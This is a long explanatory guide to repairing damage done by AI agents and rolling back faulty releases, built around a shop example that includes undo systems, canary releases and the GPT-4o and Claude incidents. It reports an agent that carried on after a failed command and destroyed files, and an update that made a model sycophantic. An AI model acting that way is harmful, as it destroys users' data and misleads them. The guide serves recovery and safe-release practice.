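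An agent should not attempt to repair damage it has caused. Vanlightly argues that the same mistaken assumptions that lead an agent to do damage can ruin its attempt at repair, and describes a user who asked Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. It moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the moves, the agent searched for the files in the folder that had never existed.

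### Repairing 400 wrong actions

Suppose the shop's stock tool wrongly reports that a $40 lamp is no longer available. Before anyone notices, the support assistant replaces the lamp with a different model in 300 orders. It refunds 60 other customers without cancelling their orders, and writes to tell 40 people that the lamp is unavailable. No parcels have shipped yet. Staff switch the assistant off and use the log to find every run that received the false stock report.

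| Wrong actions | What staff can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 300 order edits | 300, from the order history | Nothing |
| 60 refunds | 40 that haven't gone out | 20 payments, worth $800 |
| 40 emails | 25 that are still in the outbox | 15 emails that customers have received |

Staff should start with whatever has the nearest deadline:

1. Pause the outbox and delete the 25 emails.
2. Cancel the 40 refunds before the next payment run.
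3. Tell the warehouse not to pack the 300 orders yet.
4. Restore the orders.
5. Deal with the 20 payments and 15 emails.

The fourth step is the hardest, because people have kept using the shop since the assistant made its changes. Suppose 270 of the orders have not changed since then. In another 20, the customer has corrected the delivery address. In the last ten, the customer noticed the wrong lamp and chose a third model.

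Restoring the complete old version of every order would send 20 parcels to the wrong address and overwrite ten customers' choices. The repair program should instead restore only the lamp field, and only if it still contains the value the assistant wrote. This repairs 290 orders and keeps the new addresses. An employee can check the other ten in 20 minutes.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem with text files in which an agent's edit was followed by a legitimate edit to a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file for a person to resolve. In a small database, a conditional update like the one for the lamp field restored the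 old values except in records that someone had changed since. The tests didn't cover changes people make during the repair, so the shop should block edits to each order while restoring it.

Employees have to deal with the remaining 35 actions individually. The 20 customers who received a refund will still get their lamps. The shop can explain the mistake and ask them to pay again, or accept a loss of up to $800. The 15 customers who received an email need a correction. Some may already have bought a lamp elsewhere, which restoring a database can't undo.

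Repairs are harder when one action touches several systems. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system involved, so that software can find and reverse all the task's changes without undoing another agent's work. In the shop, the run number in the log could serve as this identifier if the order, payment and email systems all saved it.

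### How much an hourly snapshot can lose

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment. If the database fails and the shop takes a snapshot every hour, the shop loses half an hour of changes on average, and almost an hour if the failure comes just before the next snapshot. At 1,000 tickets a day, that is the work on about 21 tickets on average and 42 at worst.

After a wrong action, the loss can be much greater, because staff have to go back to a time before the mistake:

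**changes lost = time from the last good snapshot to the mistake + time until someone notices**

Suppose the assistant starts making mistakes at 10:50 and staff notice at 13:50. Restoring the 10:00 snapshot would discard 50 minutes of good work from before the fault and three hours of everyone's work after it, or about 160 tickets in all.

Many databases can also keep a log of every change and use it to rebuild the data as it was at any moment. The shop could then return to 10:49 and lose almost nothing from before the fault, but it would still lose the changes made in the three hours that followed. Staff can avoid this by restoring the old data to a separate database and copying only the old versions of the damaged records into the live one.

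The copies also have to last until someone notices the problem. DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*, a vendor's page, describes recovery to any moment in the past 24 hours for free users. That window would have been too short for the bad help article, which went unnoticed for three weeks. The shop could keep the detailed change log for seven days and daily copies for 60 days.

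### From GoEx to the first undo systems for agents

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, April 2024) proposed an early design for building undo into the software that runs agents. The paper argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand. An agent could therefore act first, as long as the user could undo the result or had limited the possible damage.

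GoEx offered two ways to undo database changes. It could ask the model to write a reverse command and test it on a small artificial database, or it could leave a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all) open until the user accepted the result. Leaving the transaction open gives a stronger guarantee but can make other users wait. For emails, which nobody can recall after a short time, GoEx relied on limiting access instead. Patil and colleagues described the design but did not measure how well it worked.

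Most agent research since then has given recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some way of rolling back in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

Several 2025 systems borrowed ideas from databases. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) logs each action and records which later steps depend on it, so that a failure triggers a rollback only where necessary. *SagaLLM* (2025) gives each step in a plan a compensating action and, if the plan fails, runs these in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) works out the recovery steps for an action before it runs, so a reviewer can see them before approving it.

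### Compensating for failed tasks

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) assigns the job of undoing actions to ordinary software instead of the agent. The software records every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it or looks for an alternative. If that doesn't work, the software reverses the completed steps, using pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", and tells the agent what happened.

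In a test with simulated retail customers, agents with RAC succeeded in 100% of tasks, compared with 98% for SagaLLM, 91% for an agent with recovery instructions in its prompt and 90% for an agent with no help. A harder task asked the agent to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The results from three attempts each were:

| Method | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With GPT-5.4 |
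|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Recovery instructions in the prompt | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three attempts are too few for a ranking, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it. But nothing in the table suggests that a stronger model or a better prompt will solve the problem of recovery. In most tests, RAC also relied on a language model to find the matching undo action, which adds a possible source of error. The shop can avoid this by writing its few pairs of actions and undo actions by hand.

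If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. This default is dangerous, and it would be wrong for the shop's email tool. Unknown tools should count as irreversible, which is Waghmare and Sufi's default.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles actions according to how reversible they are. It runs reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, immediately. It holds emails, which can't be undone once sent, until the whole task is ready to finish. If the task fails, the system cancels the booking and discards the unsent email.

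In one experiment, each tool call in a set of retail tasks had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving anything half done, while most alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, at 53%.

The methods differed much more on emails. In each of 500 trials, the task failed and its email should not have gone out:

| Method | Wrong emails sent |
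|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Two simpler methods that held back the email also sent none, so the shop could get this benefit from an ordinary outbox. The last row shows how much the result depends on the label. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If it releases an email and the accompanying bank transfer then fails, the email has already been sent.

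*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back more of what an agent does. The agent works on a temporary copy of its files, and outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the whole task, including where each piece of data came from. For example, an agent might summarise error logs that contain a secret key and then prepare a message with the summary. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the key.

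In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before they did any harm, while rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so it would probably do less well on others. Cordon took a median of about four milliseconds to undo changes, but that covers only changes inside the temporary copy, not messages it has already released.

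### Restoring files and databases together

An agent might change customer records in a remote database and write a report about it on its own machine. Restoring only the machine removes the report but leaves the records changed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores both. It saves the agent's files and running programs. For the database, it records the old values before each change and uses them to reverse the changes, starting with the latest. It refuses any request that it has no way to reverse.

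This made tasks only 1% to 3% slower in tests. The prototype handles only one kind of remote service, SQL databases, and assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. In a busy shop other people would be changing it, so the shop would still need the field-by-field check from the lamp example.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that restoring an agent to a checkpoint can also make it repeat actions in the outside world, unless the system records what it has already released. If the shop restored the assistant to 10:00, the assistant might repeat a refund it had paid at 10:05. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a number that stays the same when the assistant tries again, and having the payment provider reject any number it has already received.

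### Cleaning the agent's memory

After the repair, the orders are correct, but the assistant's saved notes may still contain the sentence "this lamp is no longer available". If staff switch the assistant back on, it may repeat the same mistakes.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. Erasing the context completely can also be a mistake, because in a long task the agent may need to know that an approach failed to avoid trying it again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together but keeps a separate memory of earlier attempts. Planarian leaves the old context in place and adds a notice of what it has restored and what went wrong before. The agent may still rely on an old statement despite the notice, and *Rollback the World, Keep the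 Reflection* (2026) warns that such statements can become out of date after a restore.

The shop's case is simpler because every ticket starts a new session. Staff can do the following:

1. End every open session that received the false stock report.
2. Save a copy of the affected memory notes, summaries and saved replies for the investigation, where the assistant can't read it.
3. Delete the originals, including any copies in the search index.
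4. Add a short factual note to the affected customers' records, such as "The shop cancelled this refund on 14 October because of a stock error."

An employee or ordinary software should write that note, not the assistant. To find the affected notes, staff need to know which run wrote each one. *Always-On Agents* also recommends linking every outside action to the memory records that justified it. If staff later discover that a note was false, they can find each refund that relied on it.

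### A restore drill

The shop should practise all this in its test environment at least every three months, and after any major change to its databases. Waghmare and Sufi advise checking both that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate work is still there. Someone who didn't build the backup system should run the drill, using only the written instructions:

1. Fill the test systems with invented orders, and disconnect them from real email and payments.
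2. Run a script that makes the 400 wrong actions.
3. Have colleagues make 30 legitimate changes, including some to the same orders.
4. Repair the damage without restoring the whole database.
5. Delete the test database, and restore it from the separate backup.

| Check | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Try to delete the database and its backup with the assistant's credential | The systems refuse both |
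| Delete a test volume through the dashboard, and another through the programming interface | Staff can recover both |
| Look for the wrong values after the repair | None remain, apart from orders waiting for an employee |
| Look for the colleagues' 30 changes after the repair | All 30 are still there |
| Restore the deleted database | Staff can look up orders within two hours, and at most five minutes of changes are missing |
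| Start the restored system | It doesn't send old emails or pay old refunds again |
| Ask the assistant about the lamp | It finds the lamp in stock |

During the drill, an employee should also contact the hosting provider through its emergency channel and ask which copies it keeps that don't appear in the dashboard, and how long restoring one would take on a Saturday. Crane had to find this out during the outage.

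If the restore takes six hours instead of two, about 250 tickets will arrive before staff can look up an order. The shop can decide whether to pay for a faster restore or keep a read-only copy of the previous day's orders for staff to use during the restore.

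## Returning to an earlier model, prompt or configuration

Besides repairing the orders, staff have to return to a version of the assistant that worked. Otherwise, the faulty version will keep damaging orders. With ordinary software, they would reinstall the previous version. An AI component has more parts to restore, and another company controls some of them.

### What a version consists of

| Part | What to record |
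|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and its settings, such as how long it reasons |
| System prompt | The full text |
| Harness and tools | The code, and the descriptions that the model reads |
| Policy | The rules for each tool call |
| Search index | The documents, and the software that prepared them for searching |
| Memory | The format of the notes, and which version wrote each one |

Changes to any of these parts can make the component worse. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had declined. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of them to a model:

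- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times. It reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had taken earlier steps. The repair came after 15 days.
- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. It removed the line after four days.

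The shop should therefore give each combination of parts a single release number and record it in every log entry. Release 52, for example, might consist of the model of 15 September, system prompt 31, refund policy 14 and a particular search index. The shop also needs its own copy of each part where possible. OpenAI scheduled its prompt storage service to shut down on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their prompts into their own code.

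### Why the parts have to go back together

Suppose release 53 improves search in the help articles. The search relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that software can find texts with similar meanings. Numbers from different embedding models aren't comparable. According to a reply to geco1235 in *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a company that switches models must process its entire text database again.

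Release 53 turns out to have a fault, and an employee restores the program from release 52 but leaves the new index in place. When a customer writes about a flickering lamp, the software compares an old-style list of numbers for the message with new-style lists in the index, and may retrieve articles about late parcels. No error message appears if both kinds of list have the same length.

Other mismatches cause obvious errors. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, newer Claude models reject temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If the shop restored an old configuration that uses this setting but kept a new model, the calls would fail. Mismatches that produce no error are more dangerous. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that subtle incompatibilities are more likely to cause failures when parts are tightly connected.

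The shop should revert everything, with two exceptions. If the old refund policy has a flaw that the shop has since fixed, such as allowing two $45 refunds on one order, the shop should keep the stricter policy and test the old release with it. It should also keep customers' legitimate memory notes, if the old release can read them, and remove the false ones as part of the data repair.

### The release procedure

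A cautious release makes a later return much easier:

1. Fix every version. Where the provider offers a dated model name, use it instead of a name that always points to the newest version.
2. Run the same tests on the old and new releases, several times each.
3. Send copies of live tickets to the new release without letting it affect anyone.
4. Give the new release to 10% of customers. This is a canary release, in which a small share of users gets a new version before everyone else.
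5. Compare these customers' tickets with the other 90% from the same days.
6. Expand to 25%, 50% and then everyone, or revert. Keep the old release and its index ready for at least a month.

The tests in the second step should use exactly what customers will get. Many of Anthropic's staff used a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. The prompt line also passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. Anthropic now tests every prompt change on each model separately.

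In the third step, a copied ticket could trigger a second refund in the shop. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on releasing software safely, warns that copied traffic is a poor way to find risks in systems that store data, because the two versions can influence each other. During the trial, the refund, order and email tools should therefore only record what the new release proposes. The trial still won't show how customers would respond to the replies, because they never see them.

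During the canary, the shop should keep each customer on one release, so that a follow-up message doesn't go to the other. It should run only one canary at a time, as Google strongly advises. It should compare the canary customers with other customers over the same period, because refund requests vary between weekdays and weekends, and a before-and-after comparison can make that variation look like an effect of the release. The shop also has to measure the two groups separately. In Google's example, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails on 20% of its requests, which adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

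### What triggers a return, and who decides

The team should agree on the triggers before the canary starts:

| Measurement in the canary | Trigger | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Private data sent to the wrong person, or a payment missing from the log | One confirmed case | Any employee on duty reverts at once |
| Failed tool calls, normally on 2 of 100 tickets | 8 tickets in a day | Software reverts automatically |
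| Tickets that customers reopen | Clearly more than in the other group after a week | The head of customer support decides |
| Employees who find the replies odd | Two people independently | Expansion stops until the head of customer support has read a sample |

The second trigger is high to avoid false alarms. With 100 canary tickets a day, a trigger at double the normal rate, or four tickets with failed calls, would go off by chance on about one day in seven. Eight or more tickets would have failed calls by chance on about one day in 1,000. But if the rate rose to 5%, the daily count would usually stay below the trigger, so someone should also compare the weekly totals.

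As with stopping and restarting the assistant, one employee can revert it, but the head of customer support and an engineer should both agree before the canary is expanded. If they can't tell which part is at fault, they can switch off the assistant's write actions while they decide. Google recommends perhaps no more than a dozen measurements for evaluating a canary, because each one needs a carefully set limit and upkeep.

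### What a canary can find

If a fault affects a share p of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n conversations is

**chance = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

For a fault in 1 of 1,000 conversations, 3,000 conversations give a chance of 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. At 1,000 tickets a day, a 10% canary handles 100, so it needs 30 days. The table gives the figures for other faults, counting each ticket as one conversation:

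| The fault affects | Conversations for a 95% chance | Days with a 10% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | Less than 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 |

A 50% canary would reach 3,000 conversations in six days, which would still include three faulty ones on average. But if staff then took a day to react, half of all customers would be exposed during that day instead of a tenth.

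These are minimum times, because a fault can appear without anyone noticing it. If its checks catch only half the cases, the shop needs about 6,000 conversations, or 60 days. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* describes the first stage as a search for obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, with a sample too small to detect subtle effects. The formula also assumes that faults occur at random, but a weakness that only an attacker would trigger may never appear in a canary.

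Canary releases are good at catching common faults. Few shops would wait 300 days to release a new prompt, however, so a fault in 1 of 10,000 conversations will probably reach all customers and then occur about once every ten days. Access limits have to contain such rare faults. If the model tries to look up another customer's record, for example, a canary is nearly useless, but an order system that accepts look-ups only for the signed-in customer blocks the request from the first day.

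### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic (excessively flattering and agreeable). OpenAI later wrote that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and less flattering to the company. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

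OpenAI had completed most of the steps of a careful release. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and measuring whether users like the answers is a poor way to detect flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the test and user results and released the update.

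The return took several days:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | Early use and user feedback make the problem clear; late that night, OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | The full return to the previous version begins, and takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the fault, and another two to finish rolling back the model. It slowed the rollback to keep the service stable. The prompt change was a sensible stopgap, since a company can change a prompt much faster than it can replace a model for hundreds of millions of people. But it also created a combination of model and prompt that had been tested very little, so it was no substitute for the full rollback.

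Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests and committed to blocking releases over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when its metrics look good. The shop's fourth trigger is based on the same reasoning.

### Why Anthropic was slow to find three faults

OpenAI's update at least had a clear date. In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse for some users although Anthropic hadn't meant to change them at all. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

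| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent some requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | Repair began on 4 September and reached the last platform on 18 September |
| Wrong settings on one type of chip | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
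| New code exposed a hidden compiler bug | Late August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | Rolled back from 4 September, one model at a time |

Anthropic used canary groups but had difficulty recognising the faults. Sample size was hardly the problem, because a fault in 0.8% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 373 requests, and Anthropic serves millions of users. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the tests didn't reveal the decline. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly if users hadn't reported them.

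Engineers had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but the engineers didn't immediately see the connection. A canary release in early August couldn't have shown how large the problem would become, because the traffic change came more than three weeks later.

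A fixed model name therefore doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. Anthropic responded by planning continuous quality tests on its live systems. The shop can run a small version of these tests by putting 50 invented tickets with known correct outcomes through the live release every morning. It should also keep one dated list of all its changes, including those to servers and networks, and record the number of complaints alongside them. If the results get worse when the shop has changed nothing, the provider may be at fault, and restoring an old prompt probably won't help.

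### When the old model is gone

Returning to an earlier model is possible only while the provider still offers it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model fail. It announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and retired the model on 30 November. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models and three months' for specialised ones, but sometimes only two weeks' for previews. It also reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or legal reasons. The same model may have a different retirement date on a partner's cloud.

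Both companies email retirement notices to customers who are actively using a model. A team that keeps an older model only for emergencies might not count as an active user, and so might not get the notice. It should record the model's retirement date with each release and check the providers' lists every month.

A model can also become unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order restricting them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared attackers could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic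 complied, though it disagreed that the evidence justified a withdrawal.

The US government's order didn't cover US citizens, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

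Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so most products using it had probably run on another model the week before. Teams that had kept their previous release intact could return to it that evening, while those that had already deleted the old prompt and index had to rebuild them over a weekend.

The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter would hardly affect tickets about lamps, but a coding agent might get some answers from a different model. A company should therefore treat a restored model as a new release and test it again.

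### Keeping a tested fallback model

A fallback model is a second model that the shop has prepared to take over. It needs its own version of the system prompt and its own test results, because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another. The refund policy can stay the same.

A fallback from the same provider would have been enough in June, but it wouldn't help if the provider's whole service failed. One from a second provider covers both cases but costs more, because the shop needs another contract and another privacy review. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check data-handling rules and promises to customers before they redirect work to another model. It also advises them to search their software for forgotten model names and automatic fallback rules, and to record which substitute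 they used.

The main cost of keeping a fallback is repeated work. Suppose the shop makes two releases a month, and each time an engineer at $80 an hour spends four hours adapting and checking the fallback. Running 500 test tickets three times at five cents each adds $75. The total is $395 per release, or $9,480 a year. Without a fallback, employees would have to answer all 1,000 tickets a day at a cost of about $1,000, or $19,000 over 19 days, if the shop could find enough people. On these assumptions, the fallback pays for itself if it prevents one such interruption every two years. A shop with 50 tickets a day would do better to answer them by hand during an interruption.

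An untested fallback may fail when the shop needs it, for example because its access key has expired. The shop can send 1% of its tickets, about ten a day, through the fallback all year. This keeps the connection working, and the provider should also send the shop retirement notices because it is an active customer. But ten tickets a day are too few to reliably reveal rare faults, so when the fallback takes over completely, it should at first only draft replies and propose refunds for employees to approve.
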